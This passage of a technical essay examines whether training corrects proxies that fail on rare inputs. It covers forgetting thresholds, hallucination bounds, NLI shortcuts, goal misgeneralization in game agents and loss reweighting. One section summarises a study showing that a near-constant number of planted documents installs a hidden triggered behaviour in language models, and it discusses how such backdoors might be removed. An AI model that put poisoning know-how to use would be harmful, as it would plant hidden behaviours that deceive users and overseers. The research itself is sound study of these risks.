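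The retained fraction of the gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps removed about the same fraction of the original gain. Extending the line to zero gives the number of steps after which the model has lost the whole gain. From this, Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold. If the model encounters a fact at intervals longer than the threshold, the gains don't accumulate and it never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

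This would matter for the rare-gradient argument, because a share of 10⁻⁹ would be either above the threshold or below it, however long the run. But the threshold is extrapolated from a fitted line. If forgetting slows down before the gain reaches zero, part of the gain from each encounter is permanent, and enough encounters will eventually add up. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to vary with the kind of fact and how much related text the model sees.

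With batches one-sixteenth the usual size, each encounter raised the probability more, but the model forgot faster, and the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, was dozens of times shorter. One might not expect this from the earlier experiments on plain gradient descent. Larger models gained more from each encounter, but models at a later stage of training did not, so there was no sign that longer training helps a model absorb rare information faster.

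### Many copies or many examples

To correct the proxy, a model must learn a rule from different emails, and repeating one example is a poor way to teach a rule. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a search system in which a language model learns to produce a web page's address from a query. A 0.6-billion-parameter model that trained on each pair of query and page 16 times ranked the right page first for 67.4% of those pairs, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model that trained on each pair twice. But on queries absent from training, the small model's accuracy fell from 17.9% after two encounters with each pair to 14.5% after 16, close to the 13.7% it had before it trained on any of those pages. Spreading the encounters over different queries for the same page did help with new queries.

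*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for facts. Repeating one statement taught a 4-billion-parameter model to recite it, but increasing the training from 24 steps to 192 didn't improve its answers to questions that applied the fact or combined it with another. Training for 192 steps on 24 different restatements and questions worked better.

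In the OLMo experiments, identical passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot the identical passages faster. By the end of the measurements, the gains from both were similar.

A thousand garbled emails by different people should therefore correct the proxy much more than a thousand copies of one email. Fact-learning experiments are also a limited guide to the proxy, because a model that recalls a person's invented employer has to store one arbitrary association, and nothing it learns about other people helps. Garbled emails share a rule, so a model might need fewer encounters with each email than with each fact, and might need none to handle an email with a new misspelling.

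### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, no amount of skill in training can remove all errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum error rate from the number of facts that appear exactly once, extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their setting has a set of questions, such as people's birthdays, each with one correct answer chosen at random. The training text consists of N question-and-answer statements, some of which may be "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of the N statements that answer a question appearing only once. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model whose error rate satisfies

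error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, it is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the true distribution.

For example, a training set might contain 100 million statements about birthdays, 20% of them singletons. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so 2/m is 0.0055, and the third term is 0.0146. If δ is zero, the model must give a wrong birthday at least about 18% of the time when the questions come up as often as they do in training. This bound is close to the best possible, because the same theorem includes a method whose error rate is at most about 20.1%.

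The share of singletons estimates how much is missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements concern people who appear only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next statement concerns somebody who has not appeared at all. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and it will almost always guess wrong, even if it memorised every birthday in the training text, including those that appeared only once.

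A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but have a large δ. Training on cross-entropy loss tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Further training for honesty can change this. Kalai and colleagues stress that the floor applies only to calibrated models.

The theorem gives little reason to expect the proxy to survive training. It applies only to answers that follow no pattern, whereas the misspelling in a quoted email is in the context for the model to copy. A model that has learned to copy exactly can reproduce a mistake it has never seen. The floor would apply if the rare exceptions were arbitrary, for example if the proxy failed on the spelling habits of individual forum users, because no amount of text from other users would show how a new one spells "definitely".

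### Count or share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that whether a model learned one rare behaviour depended on the number of documents that taught it, rather than on their share of the training text. They planted documents in training texts to give models a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular kind of input. About the same number of documents installed the behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, although the documents were a far smaller share of the largest text. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Anthropic claims the result only for simple, low-stakes behaviours.

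This seems to conflict with the learnability threshold. A fixed number of documents spread over more text means longer intervals between them, so the largest models had more time to forget. A simple calculation shows how both results could hold. Suppose that each encounter pushes a parameter w by an amount s, and that every token of other text pulls it back by a fraction 1/M of its current value. M is then a kind of memory length, measured in tokens. After N tokens with a share ε,

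w = εMs × (1 − e^(−N/M)).

If the run is much shorter than the memory, w is close to εNs, the number of encounters times the push, so only the count matters. If the run is much longer than the memory, w levels off at εMs however long training continues, so the outcome depends on the share. With a share of 10⁻⁹ and a memory of 100 billion tokens, w never exceeds 100s, the push from 100 encounters, even though a run of ten trillion tokens contains 10,000.

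Under this model of forgetting, the near-constant count suggests that other text did little to erase the installed behaviour. If M had been 26 billion tokens for every model, the smallest would have kept about 89% of its pushes and the largest about 10%, so the largest would have needed about nine times as many documents. The count could also have stayed nearly constant because M grew with model size, and real forgetting follows a different curve. But a long memory is plausible here because ordinary text lacks the particular input, so training on it puts almost no pressure on the model to unlearn its response. The parameters involved may resemble the isolated ones that Adam moves a long way after each encounter.

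### Removal may need a different number

Souly and colleagues' result concerns installing a behaviour. Removing one by training requires text that contains the same kind of input followed by an ordinary continuation. If that text acts on the same isolated parameters and nothing else counteracts it, the number of examples needed might also be nearly constant. This is a conjecture based on symmetry, and there are reasons to doubt it applies to the proxy.

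If correcting the model that predicts a competent writer makes its predictions on edited prose worse, nearly every token in common text pushes it back towards the proxy. M is then short, and the outcome depends on the share of training text that corrects the model. A longer run on the same mixture would add corrections and the text that reverses them in the same proportion. If the model has separate parameters for quotations, M may be long enough for corrections to accumulate over the whole run.

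Correction may also be harder when the original training text contained little about the subject. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training several models on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model ever learned or kept the new information was how often the entity had appeared in the original training text. Performance on frequent entities improved briefly and then got worse, while performance on rare ones hardly improved, and the models never learned some of the updates. Replacing what a model has learned about a rare subject can thus be difficult even when it trains on documents that contain the new facts. This result concerns facts, such as those about a place, and may not apply to rules, such as one about quotation.

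### How data preparation changes the count

Before training, developers usually remove duplicates, filter out text they consider poor, and decide how many passes, or epochs, to make through each source. DeepMind's Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, 1.24 through the main collection of web pages and 0.13 through the code site GitHub. Something that occurred 100 times in each source would have come up 340 times from Wikipedia, 124 from the web pages and 13 from GitHub.

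When the length of a training run is fixed, filtering changes how often a kind of text appears in training only if it removes that text at a different rate from everything else. Suppose a collection of ten trillion tokens contains 10,000 garbled quotations. If a filter discards a random half of the collection and the run goes through the remainder twice, garbled quotations still appear about 10,000 times, but only about 5,000 of them are distinct. If the filter instead keeps the better-edited half, perhaps only 500 survive, and they appear about 1,000 times over two passes.

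Filters seem to change the relative frequency of facts less. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each quiz question in five text collections, including C4, a filtered selection of web pages. Ranking the questions by these counts gave nearly the same order in every collection, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical order). This is weak evidence about misspellings, because a quality filter may target them directly.

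Removing duplicates lowers the raw count but makes the remaining encounters more varied. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises consistent findings that repetition makes models memorise exact text, and that careful deduplication reduces memorisation and often improves performance. This may be partly because models forget paraphrases more slowly. However, a reply that quotes a whole message closely resembles the original, so a program that removes near-duplicates might keep the original and delete the reply, along with its evidence against the proxy.

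Repeating epochs increases how often a model sees each example but adds no new ones. In the 2026 experiments on updated facts, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the same documents for 100 epochs. The loss on those documents fell steadily and then levelled off, but recall of the facts peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed. Training for a few epochs on a large and varied text is much less extreme than this test, which used a small set of documents. But even a few epochs reduce the advantage of learning the rule over memorising each garbled email.

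## What happens when a proxy fails on a known, small share of the training data?

In some experiments, models gave up a shortcut when one training example in a thousand contradicted it, while in others they kept a shortcut that failed on one example in a hundred. The outcome depended on the share of exceptions, what the model already knew, and how hard the exceptions were to learn. Most of this research uses classifiers and game-playing agents, because researchers can count the exceptions in the training data or add a chosen number.

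### Word overlap as a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made from its own words. That assumption fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", because then the judge did the paying.

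McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for three such shortcuts in models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. The lexical overlap rule accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words. The subsequence rule accepts one only if it appears in the premise as an unbroken string, and the constituent rule only if that string is also a complete grammatical unit. McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MNLI that support and contradict each rule:

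| Rule | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Contradicting share of all pairs | Contradicting share of pairs the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 0.066% | 11% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 0.018% | 5% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 0.015% | 5% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The last two columns differ so much because most hypotheses in MNLI contain a word missing from the premise, and the rules make no prediction for those pairs.

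The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning that a dropped negation signals a contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

To see which rules the models had learned, the researchers generated a test set called HANS, with 30,000 new pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer for only half of them. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on that half. On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT was always wrong when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, even though other research suggests that it can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues explain this in a way that is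 close to step 3 of the rare-gradient argument. They say that when a shortcut usually works, the loss does little to make a model learn the harder cases.

However, SPINN, a model that receives the grammatical structure of each sentence as part of its input, did markedly better on the subsequence and constituent exceptions than two other models trained on the same data. The few exceptions in MNLI therefore contained a usable signal, but whether a model used it depended on its inductive bias.

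The researchers then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data. Half were exceptions, so exceptions made up about 3.5% of the enlarged set. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, apart from one that ignores word order and so cannot solve some of the cases. In another test, the added data included passive sentences that don't imply the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then rejected every valid inference from a passive, so it had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

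### What a few hundred exceptions taught pretrained models

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretrained models do better on such exceptions. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI, or 0.19%, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't imply it. McCoy and colleagues found 261, and neither paper explains the difference.

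A model with BERT's design but no pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, about what it would get by always answering "implied". The pretrained BERT scored 62.5%. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. If the two pretrained models were right on nearly all the pairs where the shortcut works, they were right on roughly 25% and 54% of the pairs where it fails.

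To test whether this improvement depended on the exceptions in MNLI, the researchers removed pairs that contradicted the shortcut, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After the largest removals, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing equally many random pairs did not cause this drop. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning the right rule from a few examples, rather than teaching it to them in advance.

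How many exceptions were needed is less clear. The paper's text says that 6.4% of the counterexamples were removed, while its figure gives fractions of the training data. If the 6.4% refers to the training data, the researchers removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. Pairs with partial overlap would then have supplied much of the evidence against the shortcut.

The models mostly learned the kinds of exception they had seen. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the broadest rule, lexical overlap. BERT scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests this rule, but only 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. Training could also unevenly weaken the proxy of predicting what a competent writer would write, so that a model learns to reproduce misspellings but still corrects repeated words.

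Tu and colleagues also studied 364,000 pairs of questions, where the task is to decide whether both questions mean the same thing. The shortcut is to say yes if they contain the same words. It fails on 247 pairs, or 0.07%, because changing the order of the words can change the meaning. On a test set of such difficult pairs, BERT scored only 36.1%, and more pretraining helped little. These exceptions are also harder to learn than those in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs. The share of exceptions needed to correct a shortcut can therefore vary by shortcut.

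Training BERT on the question data and related data sets together raised its score on the difficult questions to 45.9%. Removing 228 exceptions from the question data, about 0.06% of the pairs, cut the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs cut it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 91.3% in all three cases, so the drop wasn't visible in the usual measure of performance.

### Ten exceptions in ten thousand

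Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, generated training sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well, one grammatical and one superficial. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither. They then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with exceptions to the superficial rule, whose labels fitted only the grammatical rule.

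They tried this with 20 pairs of rules and with versions of RoBERTa that had read different amounts of text in pre-training. Over all the tasks, the grammatical rule began to overtake the superficial one at these points:

| Words of pre-training text | Exceptions in 10,000 sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 100 | 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 | 0.3% to 1% |
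| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way with none | 0% |

Results varied by task. Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length even with no exceptions in the training data, but they had a strong tendency to rely on capital letters. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalisation, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 exceptions before they relied on the verbs, while the one pretrained on about 30 billion words needed ten.

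Most of the models with less pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when no other rule fit the data, so they could already represent the feature but tended not to rely on it. More pretraining weakened that tendency. Ten exceptions could therefore be enough to correct one model but not another, even if they made up the same share of the training data.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes a related test in which models turn statements into questions. A model can form a correct question from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" by following either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. Only the second rule works for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where a clause interrupts the main sentence. The researchers removed sentences with such interruptions from the training data, and they attribute which rule a model learns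 to how complex the data are.

### Agents that go to the usual place

The CoinRun agent described earlier learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) varied how often the coin was somewhere else. Placing it randomly in 2% of the training levels, or 2,000 of the standard 100,000, made the agent much less likely to run past it. Placing it randomly in more levels reduced this behavior further.

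Counting collected coins can hide the fact that an agent has learned a proxy, because an agent that ignores the coin often touches it on the way. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent with the coin always on the right and then tested it with coins in random places. The agent didn't seek out the coins but still collected 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

Exceptions also differ in how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner and then gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the area was quite large. Until then, the cheese was often outside the corner but never far from it. In CoinRun, a fairly small area was enough to correct the proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with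 coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares of levels where the proxy fails, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They used three mazes. In the first, cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and could usually use every key. In the corner and key mazes, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy unless exceptions made up about 10% of levels. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The program kept generating new levels, so the number of exceptions grew with the length of training.

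A theorem in the same paper shows why a low share makes this possible. Suppose an agent's total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each exception, so its average reward is at most ε below the best possible, where ε is the share of exceptions. If training accepts any agent whose average reward is within τ of the best, and ε is no larger than τ, it may accept this one. The earlier calculation of excess loss as ε × K uses similar reasoning, but K has no upper limit, whereas the reward lost on an exception is at most 1. The theorem does not determine which of the acceptable agents training will produce.

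Language models are probably easier to correct than the agents in these experiments. An agent that misses the cheese gets no reward, but it isn't shown where the cheese was, whereas the training text always gives a language model the right token. Abdel Sadek and colleagues often got better results with agents when the training program searched for levels on which the agent did badly, which raises the share of levels where the proxy fails.

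### Longer training or a larger share?

A larger share of exceptions generally helped, while longer training at the same share gave mixed results. Longer training helped most in the inference experiments by Tu and colleagues. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues reported 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that fine-tuned for fewer passes. The training loss on pairs that contradicted the shortcut took more than 15 passes to approach zero.

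Warstadt and colleagues found in preliminary tests that longer fine-tuning was no more effective, so they used five passes over the training data. In the dish maze, training for substantially longer made the agents only slightly more robust.

Longer training may have helped BERT because the ordinary pairs eventually had little effect on its updates. Each training pair has one fixed label, so once the model gives that label a probability close to 1, the pair produces almost no gradient. Much of the remaining gradient then comes from the exceptions. A language model in pre-training may never reach that stage, because unpredictable text keeps producing gradients.

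Another difference is that BERT was trained on the same 727 exceptions in each of ten passes, or about 7,270 times in total. A longer pre-training run on fresh text would contain new exceptions, which should be better for learning a general rule.

### Word frequencies and n-grams as proxies for prediction

Language models also learn and later stop relying on proxies when trained on next-token prediction. An n-gram rule predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from the training text. A unigram rule uses only the word's frequency, a bigram rule uses one previous word, and a trigram rule uses two. These rules are proxies because they predict well wherever the next word depends mainly on the few words before it. In the quoted email, a bigram rule would predict "cancel" after "Please" far more strongly than "cancle". It makes the same mistake as the model that predicts a competent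 writer, because it doesn't use the original message.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared such rules with the predictions of 1,418 saved versions of language models, which had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three designs. Early in training, the models' predictions followed word frequency most closely. They then came to resemble predictions from bigrams, then trigrams, and so on up to five-word sequences, the longest tested. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse.

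The researchers also tried to predict the models' log probabilities from a word's frequency, its five-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. When the influence of frequency peaked, these three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. That share then fell, most sharply for the largest models, but stayed above half.

Language models replace n-gram rules during training, so learning a proxy first doesn't by itself prevent a model from moving on to a better one. But n-gram rules differ from next-token prediction on far more inputs than the proxies in the rare-gradient argument do. If a trigram rule added one nat of loss on one token in ten, the excess loss would average 0.1 nats per token, ten million times the excess from a 10-nat error on one token in a billion. The replacement of n-gram rules therefore shows that training corrects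 common errors, which is consistent with the rare-gradient argument.

Late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than their five-gram probabilities would suggest. Larger models moved further from the short n-grams, perhaps because they could learn more complex patterns. The remaining preference for common words could be left over from an early proxy, but it needn't be an error. Many five-word sequences are so rare that their counts are unreliable, so even an excellent predictor would take a word's overall frequency into account.

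The order of these phases is also evidence about whether a model first learns to copy misspellings or to correct them. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that the components that continue a pattern from earlier in the context develop only after a model has learned n-grams from its training text. A model might therefore start by predicting "cancel" from n-gram counts and only later learn to copy "cancle". The contest results on repeated sentences suggested, less directly, that copying comes first.

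### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

Even the smallest share in the maze experiments, one level in 100,000, is 10,000 times larger than a share of 10⁻⁹. The 727 exceptions in MNLI make up a share nearly two million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Still, ten passes through MNLI give roughly 7,270 encounters with exceptions, close to the 10,000 that a share of 10⁻⁹ would give in a run of ten trillion tokens.

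The two cases differ much more in how much the rest of the batch dilutes each exception. BERT trained on batches of 32 pairs, and about one batch in 17 contained an exception, which contributed 1/32 of the average gradient. In the large run, about one batch in 250 would contain an exception, and it would contribute one part in 4 million, a share 125,000 times smaller. Even with Adam, the success of a few hundred exceptions in MNLI is therefore a poor guide to the large run if the correction uses heavily shared parameters.

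The effect of an exception also depends on what the model has already learned. The classifiers had learned much about grammar in pre-training, so a few exceptions only had to change which features they relied on. A language model early in pre-training still has to learn those features. Later in the run, once it can copy other words from quoted messages, a few garbled emails might be enough to extend that ability to misspellings. Chang and colleagues found no such benefit from earlier training, but they tested invented facts, where a model has less chance to reuse an existing ability.

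## Can changing the weights in the loss correct rare divergences?

Giving rare inputs more weight in the loss can correct a proxy faster, and even a weight far smaller than 1/ε can make a large difference. But it is hard to know which inputs to weight, because there are few signs of where a proxy fails when it agrees with next-token prediction almost everywhere. Some methods that set the weights automatically weaken the correction, because they give less weight to tokens on which the model is confidently wrong.

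### What a weight does to the gradient

Standard training applies the same cross-entropy loss at every position, as *CHERRY* (2026) notes, so each kind of text counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A loss weight changes this by multiplying the loss on chosen tokens:

L_w(θ) = −(1/N) Σ wₜ log p_θ(xₜ | cₜ).

If every token in the divergence set has weight w and every other token has weight 1, the expected gradient against the proxy becomes w times as large. If the divergence set is a fraction ε of all tokens, setting w = 1/ε makes it count as much as all the other text combined. For ε = 10⁻⁹, that means a weight of a billion.

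Such a large weight makes training erratic. In the ten-trillion-token run, one batch in 250 contains an encounter. With a weight of a billion, that encounter adds 250 times a single token's gradient to the batch average, even after division by the batch's 4 million tokens. If an encounter's unweighted gradient is about as large as an ordinary token's, the weight raises the variance of single-token gradients by a factor of about a billion and makes the typical noise about 32,000 times as large.

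Gradient clipping would cancel most of the weight. The earlier last-layer gradient has length 71, so a clipping threshold of 1.0 would divide the weight of 4 million by at least 71, leaving an effective weight of at most about 56,000.

A smaller weight brings most of the benefit. A weight multiplies the signal in the earlier signal-to-noise ratio by w, but it also adds noise of about ws√(εN), because the number of encounters varies by chance. With s for the push from one encounter and σ for the random push from an ordinary token, the ratio becomes

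wεNs / √(σ²N + w²s²εN).

For a run with 10,000 encounters, and with s equal to σ, this gives:

| Weight w | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 32,000 (1/√ε) | 71 |
| 1 billion (1/ε) | 100 |

The ratio can't go above 100, the square root of the number of encounters, because a weight makes each encounter count for more but doesn't add more encounters.

Under Adam, a loss weight has little effect on isolated parameters because Adam already rescales their gradients. It has more effect on shared parameters. For a parameter that all text affects, a loss weight of 1,000 would raise the total movement from about five learning rates to about 5,000, well above the random drift of 1,600.

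A weight can't resolve a real conflict with common text. In the example with two equally likely continuations, a gap of 10⁻⁹ between the true and predicted probabilities stopped the correction. A weight of ten million would let the correction continue until that gap reached 0.01. But this would make the model a worse predictor overall, because it would add about 0.0002 nats per token to the loss on common text, which is 20,000 times the loss the proxy originally added.

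### Weighting contexts and weighting tokens

A weight can also change which prediction is best. If token v has weight w_v in context c, the probabilities that minimise the weighted loss are

p(v | c) = w_v p*(v | c) / Σ_u w_u p*(u | c).

If the weight depends only on the context, it cancels out and the true probabilities remain the best prediction, but a weight that depends on the next token changes the best prediction. Suppose the developers find quoted emails in which the copy repeats "cancle" and give those tokens a weight of 1,000, but leave the weight at 1 where the writer fixed the mistake. The best probability for "cancle" then rises from 0.95 to 0.99995, and the model learns that writers almost never correct a quotation. To avoid this, the developers have to select quotations before looking at how they continue.

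Weighting tokens by their overall rarity has the same flaw. Suppose "cup" has a probability of 0.5 after "She poured the tea into the" and "mug" has 0.1, but "mug" is a tenth as common in the whole text and so gets ten times the weight. The prediction that minimizes the weighted loss then makes "mug" twice as likely as "cup".

Kunstner and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the loss with gradient descent on four problems. They weighted each class by 1/π or 1/√π, where π is the class's frequency, and measured progress on the unweighted loss. Weighting by 1/√π consistently did better than no weighting, although it sometimes caused spikes in the loss. Weighting by 1/π helped on a linear model and on digit images with added rare classes, but did worse on a small language model and on photographs. The researchers attribute the worse results to the changed objective. Combining either scheme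 with Adam brought no improvement over Adam alone.

The experiment supports the idea that weighting the loss can make up for a small gradient. To correct the proxy, however, a developer would have to weight rare contexts instead of rare tokens.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Weights can lose most of their effect when training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of this effect had gone. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, after pooling nine runs for each weight. Models that differed only in their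 random starting values agreed 78% of the time.

The effect faded because the networks could classify every training image correctly. Once a network does this, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making every answer more confident. When the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by a large margin m, the loss on that example is about e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying this loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. As the margins grow without limit, a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the reported failures all involved losses with an exponential tail like this one.

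Later work largely confirms the pattern. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and found the same fading. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) showed that for linear models that can separate the classes perfectly, weights still change how fast training converges. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed this difference in speed directly by training a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

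Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the delay with a simplified model in which the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the distinctions between common classes are about √R times as strong as those between rare classes. Weights of 1/√π, where π is the class frequency, exactly compensate for this difference, so the simplified model learns all the distinctions at about the same rate. It reaches the same final state with or without the weights.

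In pre-training on fresh text, unlike in these experiments, unpredictable text keeps the loss well above zero, so margins don't grow without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting still faded when they flipped 5% of the training labels at random. But their network could memorise the flipped labels over many passes, and a language model that goes through trillions of tokens once doesn't have that opportunity.

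A language model may still be able to correct the proxy without harming its other predictions. The weight then affects only how fast the correction happens, but speed can determine how much of the error is corrected because a training run has a fixed length. In the toy problem with gradient descent, a weight of 1,000 would let one run remove 92% of an error with a frequency of 10⁻⁹, instead of 0.25%.

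### Training on the worst group

Developers can also adjust the loss weights during training based on the model's errors. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss on the group with the highest loss, a method called group DRO. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales the model's updates by these weights.

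One of their data sets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so the background is a good proxy for the kind of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, show a waterbird on land. Accuracy on the worst group was:

| Setting | Ordinary loss, training images | Ordinary loss, new images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, new images |
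|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both methods fit every training image, so no group had any loss left for group DRO to reduce. Group DRO still did better on new waterbird images, but it barely improved results on two other data sets. The networks had apparently learned the exceptions one by one while still relying on the background.

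A strong penalty on large parameters, or early stopping, kept the networks from fitting all the training data. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on the rare group then fell far below the 60% reached under the standard settings. Group DRO prevented this drop. Pre-training resembles these two settings more than the standard ones, because a language model can't fit all its text either. This supports the rare-gradient argument's claim that training on an average loss neglects rare cases, but it also suggests that explicit weights would have a large effect in pre-training.

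Fixed weights worked less reliably than group DRO. In a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with equal sampling, which draws equally from every group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On MNLI, it was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal sampling seems to have emphasized the smallest group in MNLI too much, at the expense of the others.

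Group DRO requires someone to divide the data into groups in advance, although Sagawa and colleagues report some success with imperfect divisions. With text, the algorithm would also keep raising the weight on a group of random passwords, which would always have the highest loss because nobody can predict them. The model has nothing to learn from such a group. For language models, the weights would have to depend on the excess loss (the part that a better model could remove), which nobody can calculate for natural text.

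### Losses that discount surprising tokens

The mathematical form of the loss also acts as a weight. Let f(p) be the loss when the model gives probability p to the token that comes next. That probability changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), so the signal that raises the correct token's logit is

−f′(p) × p × (1 − p).

For the log loss, f(p) = −log p, this gives 1 − p, as before. For f(p) = −p, the signal is p(1 − p), which nearly vanishes when the model is confidently wrong. Both belong to the family f(p) = (1 − p^α)/α, whose signal is p^α(1 − p). The log loss is the limit as α approaches 0, and α = 1 gives the same gradients as −p.

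| Loss | Signal at p = 0.001 | Signal at p = 0.5 | Signal at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log p | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −log p, ignoring tokens with p below 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −p | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| (1 − p¹⁰)/10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.035 |

The proxy gives "cancle" a probability of 0.001, so replacing the log loss with −p makes the correction about 1,000 times weaker, as if the share had dropped from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹². Ignoring tokens with probabilities below 0.2 removes the correction.

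Yet such losses can improve fine-tuning. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared them across eight models and seven subject areas in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. After fine-tuning on worked mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.00% accuracy on five tests with the log loss, 32.75% with −p, and 32.04% with the log loss restricted to tokens with a probability above 0.2. On medical questions, the log loss and −p gave similar results.

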